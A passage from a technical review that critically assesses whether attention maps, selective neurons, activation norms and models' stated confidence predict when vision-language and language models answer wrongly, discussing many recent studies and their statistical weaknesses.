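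### The dog with the red collar

In one VQAv2 image, a dog on a surfboard wears a clearly visible red collar. When asked "Is the dog wearing a collar?", PaliGemma answered "No". Its attention formed a single cluster on the dog, with a spatial entropy of 0.321, among the lowest 15% in the dataset. If either measure of focus predicted correctness, this should have been one of the model's more reliable answers.

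The hidden-state probe flagged the answer as unreliable. Mann and colleagues also decoded the model's hidden state layer by layer to see which answer it favoured. Support for "yes" rose over the first ten layers and then fell back by layer 14. The example is good evidence against the heatmap but weaker evidence for the probe, because the model gave its wrong answer a probability of only 54.6%, which would also have given a reviewer reason to check it.

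The researchers found similarly well-focused maps in about 15% of 100 LLaVA failures. In one case, the model answered "No" when asked whether there was a chair, even though all its attention was on a chair. Attention was scattered for about 22% of right answers, mostly to questions about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day.

The researchers think these two patterns explain the correlation near zero, since focus misleads in opposite directions for different types of question. If they are right, focus could still be informative within one type. Counting questions show why mixing types is a problem. LLaVA was asked to count the baseball players in an image of three, and its attention formed three clusters, which is just what the task requires. The cluster count treats this as a less focused map than one with a single bright area. (LLaVA answered "Four", with a probability of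 92%.)

POPE is a partial check because it contains only one type of question, and focus still predicted correctness no better than chance there. But some of its questions are about objects that are not in the image, so there is no right place to look. If attention is usually focused when the object is present and scattered when it is absent, focus would help predict whether the right answer is "yes" or "no", but a scattered map would be normal for a correct "no". Analysing the "yes" and "no" answers separately would show whether this has hidden a relation between focus and correctness.

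### Weak points of the study

All three models are small and date from 2023 or 2024. Mann and colleagues acknowledge that attention could be more closely tied to correctness in larger or differently designed models. Their explanation for the failure fits only part of their data. In LLaVA, attention narrows sharply at the second layer, barely changes for about 28 layers and spreads out again at the end, so they describe the map as a stale record of what the model processed much earlier. PaliGemma does not show this pattern, but the focus of its attention also predicted correctness no better than chance.

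The May and June write-ups report different results for the hidden-state probe. In May, PaliGemma's AUROC on LLaVA-Bench was 0.834. In June, Mann and colleagues reported 0.738, the same as its AUROC on POPE. LLaVA (0.956) and Qwen2-VL (0.971) also had identical AUROCs on the two benchmarks in June. The benchmarks are so different that three matches to the third decimal place are very unlikely to be a coincidence, and a copying error seems more plausible.

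The probe's advantage also depends on the benchmark. The table shows the June results for the two larger ones.

| Model | VQAv2: confidence | VQAv2: probe | TextVQA: confidence | TextVQA: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.559 | 0.745 | 0.563 | 0.721 |
| PaliGemma | 0.892 | 0.795 | 0.859 | 0.806 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.892 | 0.778 | 0.774 | 0.852 |

For PaliGemma, output confidence beat the probe on both benchmarks, even though confidence had been close to chance on POPE. Someone who chose a signal from the POPE results alone would have discarded the better one. The type of probe also matters. A linear probe on LLaVA's last layer reached only 0.620 on POPE, compared with 0.725 for the neural network trained on attention maps. These problems affect the ranking of the alternatives more than the result for focus, which is the same in both write-ups.

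In the masking experiment, accuracy fell by 8.2 points in LLaVA and 11.3 points in PaliGemma when the researchers hid the 30% of patches with the most attention. Hiding any 30% of an image could lower accuracy, and they report no control in which they hid 30% of the patches at random, although they did use a random control when they switched off neurons. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the patches with the most attention matter more than others.

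Hiding part of an image can even improve accuracy. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered images of familiar things, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or a third leg to a chicken, and asked five leading models of the time to count the stripes or legs. The models averaged 17% accuracy and mostly gave the familiar number. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, probably because the background had made the familiar answer more likely. The effect of masking therefore depends heavily on what the mask hides, and only a control can show how much of a drop in accuracy is due to attention.

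### How averaging can hide focused heads

Mann and colleagues averaged the heads' maps before they measured entropy, and the order matters. Suppose one head puts all its attention on patch A and another puts all of its attention on patch B. Each head has an entropy of 0, the lowest possible value. The averaged map has a weight of 0.5 on each patch, and its entropy is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

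If both heads instead divide their attention equally between A and B, each head has an entropy of ln 2, and so does the averaged map. This averaged map is identical to the one in the previous case, where each head put all its attention on a single patch.

The entropy of an averaged map equals the average entropy of the heads plus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the heads differ. LLaVA-1.5 has 32 heads per layer. If each head put all its attention on a different patch, the averaged map would have an entropy of ln 32, or 3.47, and would look scattered. Averaging over the tokens of an answer can also make the map look scattered when attention moves from one object to another between words.

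Finding no relation in averaged maps therefore doesn't rule out one in individual heads. HeadEntropy, which predicted correctness fairly well in several text models, measures the spread in each head before averaging. The models and tasks also differed, so the order of averaging is only one possible reason for the different results.

The size of an object can also distort entropy. When attention lies entirely on one object and is spread evenly over it, the entropy is ln 100, or 4.6, for a sofa that covers 100 patches and ln 4, or 1.39, for a cup that covers four. In *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy*, Song, Luo and colleagues (2026) avoid this by using a separate model to divide the image into types of object, such as "sofa" and "dog". They add up each head's attention within each type and calculate the entropy over the types, which gives 0 for both the sofa and the cup.

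With this measure, Song and colleagues did find a link between focus and errors. They asked LLaVA-1.5 to describe images and compared the objects it mentioned correctly with those it had made up. Entropy tended to be lower for the real objects, most clearly in the middle layers. Mann and colleagues found no such link in the same family of models. The order of averaging and the use of whole objects may explain the difference, and so may the task. An object described correctly is always somewhere in the image for the model to attend to, but there is no such place when the correct answer to a yes/no question is "no".

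### Attention on the right place

Entropy and the cluster count describe only the shape of a map. A map can be concentrated entirely on a lamp when the question is about the dog. To check whether attention is in the right place, researchers need a label for that place, much as Viviano and colleagues needed masks for their X-rays.

*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset in which people had marked the part of each image that contains the evidence for the answer. It compared the attention on marked and unmarked patches, separately for right and wrong answers. In the deeper layers of models from several families, marked patches received much more attention than unmarked ones even when the answer was wrong. These failures included refusals, made-up answers and partial answers.

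Their AUROCs, between 0.79 and 0.85 for six models, measure how well attention separates marked from unmarked patches within an image, so they don't indicate how well it separates right answers from wrong ones.

Liu and colleagues then darkened the parts of each image that had received little attention and asked the question again. The share of exactly right answers rose by 3.6 to 11.1 percentage points in eight models. They interpret this as a sign that models locate the evidence but fail to use it. For technical reasons, they could not extract attention from four of the eight, so they used maps from another model, Qwen2.5-VL. The gains in those four show that highlighting helps, but not that the models had found the evidence themselves. In the other four, with their own maps, accuracy rose by 4.6 to 6.5 points. Attention can therefore help improve answers even if it is a poor way to predict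 which ones are correct.

Attention to the right part of the image can also correlate with correctness. Sinha, Kanade and colleagues (2026), in *Mind's Eye*, gave models visual puzzles such as mental rotation and paper folding, with the answer options shown in the image. For 200 puzzles, they measured the share of attention that fell on the correct option while the model wrote its reasoning. This share correlated with correctness at 0.34, which rose to 0.41 when they corrected for attention that collects on irrelevant background patches.

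This correlation is much higher than the 0.001 and −0.012 for focus, but the measure requires the answer key, and anyone who has the key can check the answer directly. In everyday use there is no key, so one can measure attention only on the option the model chose. Sinha and colleagues report that this attention averaged 0.24 when the choice was right and 0.18 when it was wrong, with standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.07. If both distributions are roughly bell-shaped, the AUROC is about 0.71, which would make attention on the chosen option a modest signal that needs no answer key.

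That estimate needs a proper test because the published figures don't fit together. The model solved 87 of the 200 puzzles (43.5%), but its reported accuracy was only 35.7% on the quarter of puzzles with the most attention on the correct option. A positive correlation would normally put accuracy in that quarter above the average.

### The amount of attention and its texture

Another common explanation for errors is that the model paid too little attention to the image as a whole. Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *When Looking Is Not Enough*, tested this by adding up the attention on all the image patches at each layer. In one example, they asked LLaVA-1.5 whether a cricket bat was under the batter's body. The right answer was no, but the model answered "Yes" with a probability of 0.58. Its attention to the image stayed high as "Yes" became more likely, and peaked at the layer that produced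 the answer.

Cao and colleagues found another property, Laplacian energy, more useful. It measures how abruptly attention changes from one patch to the next. For a row of patches with weights xᵢ, it is the square root of the sum of the squared differences xᵢ₊₁ − 2xᵢ + xᵢ₋₁. The weights (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) give an energy of 1.0, and (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) give 1.87. Both rows have an entropy of ln 2, but their energies differ because energy, unlike entropy, depends on whether the attended patches are next to each other. Cao and colleagues calculate the energy for each head and then average the results.

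They applied it to questions from the MME benchmark that the model had answered wrongly, and checked what answer each layer would have given. The layer with the most attention on the image gave the right answer in 7.7% of cases, compared with 43% for the layer with the lowest energy. They describe the 43% as a brief recovery of the right answer. But MME asks yes/no questions, so random guessing would be right about half the time. The low-energy layer may just favor the wrong answer less strongly than other layers do.

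The better evidence comes from using energy to change the output. Cao and colleagues find the layer with the highest energy, where the wrong answer often starts to become more likely, and reduce that layer's influence on the next word. They tested this on image descriptions, averaging the share of descriptions that mention an object not in the image and the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image. This average fell from 32.7% to 26.2% when they selected the layer by energy, but only to 28.8% when they selected it by entropy and 30.4% by the amount of attention.

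These experiments compare layers within one answer, and they show that energy can help locate where an error forms. But a reviewer needs to know which of many answers are wrong, and an answer with high energy at some layer may still be correct. Cao and colleagues did not evaluate how well energy identifies wrong answers.

### Reasoning models from 2026

In *Don't Blink*, Raghu and Pandev (2026) studied three newer models that write out their reasoning before they answer: GLM-4.6V-Flash and two versions of Qwen3-VL. They used 300 questions from each of three benchmarks and marked the evidence in every image by hand. Attention on the marked evidence fell by 53% to 91%, depending on the model and benchmark, between the first word of the reasoning and the last word of the answer. A heatmap taken at the end of an answer can therefore misrepresent what the model attended to earlier.

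The relation between attention to the image and correctness depended on the task. On HallusionBench, which includes deliberately altered images, attention to the image was lower throughout wrong answers than right ones. In one pair of nearly identical questions about maps, GLM answered wrongly when the map had been altered and correctly when it had not. Its confidence, calculated from token probabilities, was about the same in both cases (87% and 90%), but its attention to the image dropped midway through the wrong answer. On MathVista, a set of math problems with diagrams, wrong answers started with more attention to the image than right ones and ended with less. Averaging attention over the whole answer can cancel out such a difference.

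Raghu and Pandev also tried to combine attention with the entropy of the model's output to predict errors on a benchmark they had not used for fitting. A single rule for all tasks was unreliable and often made the predictions worse. Rejecting confident answers that came with little attention to the image worked better, but only on tasks that require the model to keep referring back to the image. This lowered the error rate by up to 1.9 percentage points when 90% of answers were kept. On symbolic tasks, where a model can read the diagram once and then work from what it has written, low attention was harmless and the same rule made results worse. Using the rule therefore requires knowing the type of task in advance.

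## Strongly responding neurons and large activations

Researchers often describe a neuron by the inputs that make it respond most strongly. If a neuron in an image classifier responds almost only to cats, people naturally call it the cat neuron and suppose that the network needs it to recognise cats. Leavitt and Morcos point out that this assumes the neuron is responsible for a distinct part of the network's behaviour, which the pictures that activate it can't establish. Anyone who wants to use the neuron for oversight must also assume that the network is more likely to be right when the neuron responds strongly.

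### Removing selective neurons

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, tested whether networks depend more on selective neurons than on others. They measured selectivity with the index

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the neuron's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation for all other classes. A neuron that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has an index of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. The index is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every class and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one.

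They then ablated one neuron at a time by fixing its activation at zero, and recorded how much the loss on test images rose. The loss, which training minimises, rises when the network gives the right class a lower probability. In convolutional networks they ablated whole feature maps. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and the rise in loss was 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective feature maps tended to raise the loss less. Early layers produced most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relation. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, removing selective feature maps again raised the loss no more than removing others.

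A small rise in the overall loss can hide a large effect on one class. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) cites an experiment in which researchers removed the ten units most informative about one type of scene. The network's chance of detecting that type fell by more than 40% on average.

### Redundant neurons

Amjad and colleagues also doubted that removing one neuron at a time can reveal its importance. If two neurons carry the same information, removing either may do little harm even though the network needs one of them. Two neurons can also be informative only in combination. Suppose each is active half the time, independently of the other, and the image shows a cat whenever exactly one of them is active. Knowing the state of only one neuron then doesn't help predict whether the image shows a cat, although the two states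 together determine it.

Amjad and colleagues ranked neurons by selectivity, or by how much information each carried about the class, and removed them in that order. When they ranked all layers together, their results agreed with those of Morcos and colleagues. Within a single layer, however, removing the top-ranked neurons usually did more harm than removing random ones. They explain the difference as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds within groups disappears or reverses in the combined data. Later layers have more selective neurons but also more redundancy, so a ranking of the whole network puts easily replaced neurons near the top. In one layer of 500 neurons, the 100 most informative were enough for full accuracy, but the network lost its ability to classify images only after the researchers removed about 250.

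This explanation probably doesn't account for all of the 2018 result. Morcos and colleagues also checked each layer of their CIFAR-10 network separately and still found no positive relation in the later layers. Amjad and colleagues saw a clear relation only in fully connected networks with ReLU units. The relation was weaker with batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales activations. Morcos and colleagues used this technique in their convolutional networks.

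### Training networks to be less selective

Removing neurons from a finished network can't show whether the network had to learn selective neurons in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, addressed this by adding selectivity to the loss:

loss = classification loss − α × mean selectivity

Training reduces selectivity when α is negative and increases it when α is positive. An 18-layer network trained normally on Tiny ImageNet had a mean selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.57%. Reducing selectivity to 0.22 raised accuracy to 53.60%. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as after normal training, and below 0.10 it got steadily worse. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting, and a strong setting lowered it to about 25%.

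Selectivity might have shifted from single neurons to combinations of neurons. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that these had become less selective too. In a CIFAR-10 network, they could cut mean selectivity by a factor of about 20 while losing two percentage points of accuracy. They tested only image classifiers, but for these the results rule out the idea that more selective neurons generally make a better network.

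Selective neurons may be left over from an earlier stage of training. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed a 50-layer network as it learned to classify ImageNet photographs. Selectivity in the early and middle layers rose sharply during the first few passes through the data and then fell. Suppressing selectivity from the start impaired learning, but suppressing it from the fifth pass onwards made little difference. In the trained network, removing selective neurons did less harm than removing random ones, except in the last group of layers before the output.

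### Neuron N1512 in LLaVA-1.5

The experiments on selectivity tested whether networks need it, not whether a strong response to a particular image means the answer is right. Mann and colleagues studied both questions in vision-language models. They trained a probe on the last layer of LLaVA-1.5 that could use only a few of the 4,096 neurons. The activation of one neuron it relied on, N1512, was on average 27.2 higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Three others were only about 3 lower for right answers.

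How well this difference separates right answers from wrong ones depends on how much the neuron's activations vary. If they are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 for both right and wrong answers, a difference of 27.2 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.97, but with a standard deviation of 100, the AUROC is 0.58.

Mann and colleagues then changed the neurons and measured accuracy on 200 questions.

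| Change to the last layer | All questions | Object identification |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 100.0% |
| N1512 fixed at +100 or −100 | 54.5% | 100.0% |
| Top five probe neurons removed | 52.5% | 91.7% |
| Five random neurons removed | 54.5% | 100.0% |

Fixing N1512 at values far larger than the natural difference had no effect on accuracy. Removing the top five neurons together lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, a net loss of four correct answers. The 8.3-point drop on object identification could mean one new error in 12 questions or four in 48. Mann and colleagues conclude that a small, fragile group of neurons in LLaVA determines whether its answers are reliable, but a net loss of four answers is weak evidence for this.

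One figure caption in their May paper also conflicts with the table it cites. The caption gives a mean accuracy drop of 30.1% for removing single neurons, but in the table, removing a single neuron made no difference. The main text matches the table, reporting changes of at most 0.5 points for any of the top five neurons in six different layers, so the caption is probably wrong.

The other two models seemed much more robust. Removing the top ten probe neurons lowered PaliGemma's accuracy by 0.7 points and left Qwen2-VL's unchanged. PaliGemma's accuracy fell only from 97% to 96% when 1,000 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer were removed at random, and Qwen2-VL's went from 55% to 57% when 2,000 of 3,584 were removed. But if these were yes/no questions, 55% is close to guessing, and removing neurons could hardly have lowered it. PaliGemma's result is therefore more convincing, although it comes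 from only 100 questions.

### Medical neurons that predict errors but do not control them

N1512 could be useful in a monitor even though changing it has no effect on accuracy, because a monitor only needs a signal that predicts errors. Repairing the model would require changing a part that causes the errors.

Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, tested prediction and control on the same neurons. They gave medical questions from four datasets to three medical language models and one general one. They call wrong answers hallucinations. For each model, they chose the layer that best separated right answers from wrong ones and trained a linear probe on its neurons at the point where the answer begins. The probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.77 to 0.86.

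Selecting neurons that separated right from wrong answers well on their own clearly helped only when the probe used fewer than about 50. With 500 neurons picked at random from a layer of 11,008 or 14,336, the probe did almost as well as with the best selection, and better than with the whole layer. The top 50 neurons at one position in the text also had almost no overlap with the top 50 at another.

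However, the main figures pool datasets with very different error rates. Meditron, for example, got 74% of answers wrong on exam questions from MedQA but only 5% on a set of automatically generated questions about research papers. A probe can therefore score well on the pooled data just by recognising which dataset a question comes from. The table shows how well this alone would work, calculated from the published counts of right and wrong answers by giving each answer its dataset's error rate as its score. It compares this with the probe's results, and with those of probes trained and tested within one set of exam questions.

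| Model | Selected neurons, pooled | 500 random neurons, pooled | Dataset error rate alone | Probe within MedMCQA | Probe within MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.72 | 0.722 | 0.661 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.77 | 0.612 | 0.582 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.76 | 0.600 | 0.586 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.67 | 0.859 | 0.785 |

For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, knowing which dataset a question came from would predict correctness nearly as well as the probe, and within the exam questions the probe was only a little better than chance. This is the same pooling problem as with the mixed findings in the chest X-rays. It may also help explain why random neurons did so well, since the type of question probably affects activations throughout a layer. Llama's probe worked well within each dataset, so its neurons carry information about individual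 answers.

Vankadaru and colleagues tested whether the selected neurons control the output by raising or lowering their activations while the models answered held-out questions. They did the same with random neurons for comparison. Steering the selected neurons changed the output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for the random ones. The 95% interval for the difference of 0.004 runs from −0.0002 to 0.0096, which includes zero. Stronger steering did not make right answers more likely. None of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, including the four with Llama, showed a significant advantage for steering the selected neurons.

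Some of these tests had little chance of finding an effect, because fewer than 50 of the held-out answers were wrong. The researchers also steered only one layer at a time and leave open whether changing several layers together would work. Pooling may also explain the results for Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, because neurons that mostly reflect the type of question are poor candidates for correcting an answer.

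### Huge activations that hardly change

Language models also contain activations that are essential but can't predict errors. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a handful of activations can be 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B, they appear in two fixed dimensions of the hidden state, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. Their values stay largely the same whatever the input.

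*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes experiments in which setting these activations to zero severely damaged the model, but replacing them with their average over many inputs did little harm. The model therefore relies on them as constants, like the fixed number that a formula adds to every result, so they can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

The two replacements also show how much the method of ablation matters. Someone who only set these activations to zero might conclude that they carry vital information about the input. Morcos and colleagues saw the opposite in their image classifiers, where replacing a neuron's activation with its average did more damage than setting it to zero.

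### Activation size as a sign of familiar input

Researchers usually measure the overall size of a list of activations by its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared values. For example, the list (3, 4) has a norm of 5. In image classifiers, they have mostly used the norm for out-of-distribution detection, or spotting inputs unlike the training data.

The idea has some basis in how classifiers work. The last layer multiplies the activations by weights to get a score for each class. If the layer adds no constants, doubling every activation doubles every score. With two classes, scores of 2 and 1 give the first class a probability of 73%, and scores of 4 and 2 give it 88%. Training rewards high probabilities for the right class, so it tends to produce large activations for the kinds of images in the training set. But doubling the activations raises the probability of whichever class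 already had the highest score, even if that class is wrong.

How well the norm works depends on the layer and the network. According to *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022), the norm in the last block of an 18-layer network hardly separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones, while the norm one block earlier separated them better. *DAVIS* (2026), a detection method, still relies on familiar images having higher peak activations on average.

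In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared 44 ImageNet models and concluded that unfamiliar images do not generally produce activations with smaller norms. They studied a detector that uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's activations are from the nearest class average, relative to the usual spread. In several models, images with small norms got small distances whether or not they were familiar, so the detector accepted many unfamiliar images. Even plain black or single-colour images could pass as familiar, because they produce small activations.

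To remove the norm, they divided each list of activations by it, which turns both (3, 4) and (30, 40) into (0.6, 0.8). With the detector set to accept 95% of familiar images, the share of unfamiliar images it also accepted fell from an average of 42.5% to 34.9%, and it fell in 41 of the 44 models. One model, SwinV2-B, had failed 10 of 17 tests with simple artificial images but passed all of them after the norm was removed.

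Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would miss many errors. The 44 models average 84.4% accuracy on familiar images, so they get about one in six of them wrong.

### Activation size and reasoning

Few researchers have directly tested whether larger activations go with correct answers. In the closest test in language models, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (*The Tell-Tale Norm*, 2026) studied the norm of the hidden state. In the later layers, the norm was higher when a model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. In the last quarter of the layers, shrinking the hidden states with unusually high norms to a tenth of their size reduced accuracy much more than shrinking the same share of hidden states at random. The high-norm states evidently matter, though part of the drop may be because shrinking a large hidden state removes more than shrinking a small one.

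Zhang and colleagues also used the norm to choose among several answers to the same question. They added up the norms over all tokens and the upper two thirds of the layers, and picked the answer with the highest total. These answers were more accurate than the average candidate. However, a longer answer can have a higher total even if its activations are smaller. At a single layer, 200 tokens with a norm of 30 add up to 6,000, while 100 tokens with a norm of 50 add up to 5,000. To find out how much the norm itself contributes, we would have to compare this method with picking the longest answer.

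The result also doesn't apply when comparing answers to different questions, as a reviewer with a queue of outputs must do. In Qwen3-8B, totals were much higher on difficult benchmarks, such as the AIME mathematics competition, than on easier ones. Models make more mistakes on hard questions, so across a mixed set, high totals could well be associated with wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues caution that the norm measures how intensively a model deliberates, not whether its answer is factually correct.

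## Confidence that a model states in words or numbers

Reading a neuron or an attention map requires access to the inside of a model, which companies rarely give outsiders for their best models. Stated confidence doesn't require this access, so it works with both open and closed models. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) recommend it for this reason in *Confidence Bench*. It also needs only one run.

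### Ways of asking

*Confidence Bench* prompts models for an answer from A to D and a whole number from 0 to 100, with 50 defined as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among the four options. Other researchers have the model choose from labels, such as ten steps from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and assign a probability to each. Some researchers ask for the confidence together with the answer, some ask afterwards in a separate request, and some ask before the model has tried the question. A rating given in advance can reflect how hard the question looks, but not a mistake the model later makes in its answer.

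Small models sometimes give no usable confidence number. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five versions of each prompt. With one version, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence for only 0.2% of sentences from film reviews. With three others, the share ranged from 29% to 100% depending on the task. Averaging over the versions would have produced a moderate share and hidden the failure.

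### Too sure on hard questions, too unsure on easy ones

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, using an analysis plan registered in advance. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from law school admission tests, where their accuracy averaged 58.6%. Nearly all the models were underconfident on science questions and reading comprehension, which they mostly got right. The average gap of nine points therefore depends on the mix of tests.

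Michael and colleagues wrote a test called LifeEval, which varies difficulty while keeping the type of question the same. Each question gives a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at death and states the chance that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers compared this stated chance with the actual chance, which they took from American life tables. For a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% on average and the actual chance was 9.6%. For 20 years, they stated 80.5% and the actual chance was 92.0%. The actual chance rose by 82 percentage points between these margins, but stated confidence rose by only 46. Psychologists have seen the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues' explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal that responds to difficulty less than accuracy does.

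The stated confidence of the five reasoning models had an average correlation of 0.94 with the actual chance, compared with 0.48 for the other six models. LifeEval is a favourable test, though, because the question states the margin, and a margin of 20 years is obviously easier than a margin of one. Most questions contain no such hint of how likely the model is to be wrong.

The stated confidence of small models can be much further from their accuracy. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested five small models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions with ten options. Accuracy was between 16% and 29%. Average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than accuracy, and 25 to 60 points higher than the probability the models assigned to their answers. On easier tasks, stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than token probability and sometimes worse.

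### Fifteen models against a guessing baseline

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 leading models of the time on 200 questions of four types. These were spatial puzzles, precise calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. They scored the models with the Brier score. A model that guesses among four options and always states 25% would score

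0.25 × (0.25 − 1)² + 0.75 × (0.25 − 0)² = 0.1875

Five of the 15 models did worse than this baseline.

The baseline is harder to beat than it looks for a model of middling accuracy. A model that gets half the questions right and always states 50% is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.25. A model that stated its own overall accuracy, a, for every question would score a(1 − a), which is a fairer comparison. The last column of the table gives this figure, calculated from the published accuracies.

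| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score for always stating own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.1 scored worse than the guessing baseline but better than it would have by stating the same confidence every time, so its confidence carried information about which answers were right. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored better by stating the same number every time. The two best models scored about the same as the human tester, a single volunteer with internet access and one minute per question.

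The best models probably owe some of their success to recognising the type of question. A model can score well by stating 25% for every unknowable fact and 95% for every calculation, even if it cannot tell a right calculation from a wrong one. The pooled findings in the chest X-rays had the same problem.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Stated confidence has predicted correctness very well on short factual questions. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.956 for a DeepSeek model and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet on 99 trivia questions, with calibration errors below 0.05. But the DeepSeek model got about 91% of the questions right, leaving only nine wrong answers, so changing the stated confidence for one of them could move its AUROC by up to 0.11.

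At the other extreme, *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) describes a language model that runs on users' own devices. Its stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8%, but the AUROC was 0.471, just below chance. Other models of similar size were also close to chance. In the comparison with HeadEntropy, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.655, between these extremes.

A recent test on open mathematical problems separates ranking from calibration especially clearly. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. It stated a probability for each before trying. The researchers then removed problems that someone had already solved or that had no clear true-or-false statement, which left 87.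 The model's stated probabilities averaged 61.7%, but it solved nine problems (10.3%). Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time.

The order of the probabilities was still useful. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given at least 75%, compared with 5 of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.714, with a 95% interval from about 0.52 to 0.91 under a standard approximation. The interval is wide because there were only nine successes, and the true uncertainty is larger still because some of the solved problems shared a method. A mathematician could reasonably use the probabilities to decide which problem to give the model first, but not to estimate how many it will solve.

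A model can also have a low calibration error without being able to tell which of its answers are correct. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), models wrote research-level proofs in theoretical computer science and stated their confidence in each. A verifier accepted only 1.8% of the proofs from Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, and the model's calibration error was 2.5 points. GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting had 18.1% of its proofs accepted and a calibration error of 10.8 points. *TCSAlgBench* points out that a model that expects nearly every proof to fail gets a low calibration error even if it can't pick out the few that succeed.

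Comparing models by their stated confidence can mislead. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked several leading models to read values from charts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated about 98% confidence on average, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.3%. Claude Fable 5 was as accurate as GPT-5.6 Sol but stated only 89.3% confidence. When the models had to find evidence in folders of financial documents, they stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong.

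On unusual tasks, models can even be more confident in their wrong answers than in their correct ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six models could tell an author's age from a text written in a misleading style. For five of them, confidence was unrelated to correctness or higher for wrong answers. Sending these models' low-confidence answers to a human would therefore not have been a reliable way to catch their errors, although a single narrow task is weak evidence of how often this happens. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports the more common pattern for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Their stated confidence was too high throughout but still helped to rank successes above failures.

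### Committing to an answer or abstaining

If stated confidence is only loosely related to correctness, it may be measuring something else. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested the idea that it reflects a model's readiness to stand by its answer. The experiment, carried out at Google DeepMind, has three steps:

1. The model answers a question.
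2. In a separate request, it sees the question and its answer and rates its confidence.
3. In another request, it sees the question and its answer again and decides whether to give the answer to a user (commit) or say "I don't know" (abstain).

The first two steps don't mention the later decision, and the prompt for the decision doesn't include the rating. That prompt does include an instruction to be cautious and a warning that some questions have no correct option.

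Kumaran first tested four models that answer without writing reasoning: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. Each model answered 2,000 factual questions with four options and 500 science questions from MMLU-Pro. For comparison, Kumaran used the probability each model assigned to its chosen option, after using separate questions to rescale the probabilities and improve their calibration.

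Stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.65 when models used the ten labels and 0.51 to 0.68 when they used numbers. Calibrated token probability did better, at 0.62 to 0.80. Kim and Kang had found that stated confidence did better, but they scored whole written answers after a bare question. Kumaran used a cleaner measure, the probability of a single option when the model chose it.

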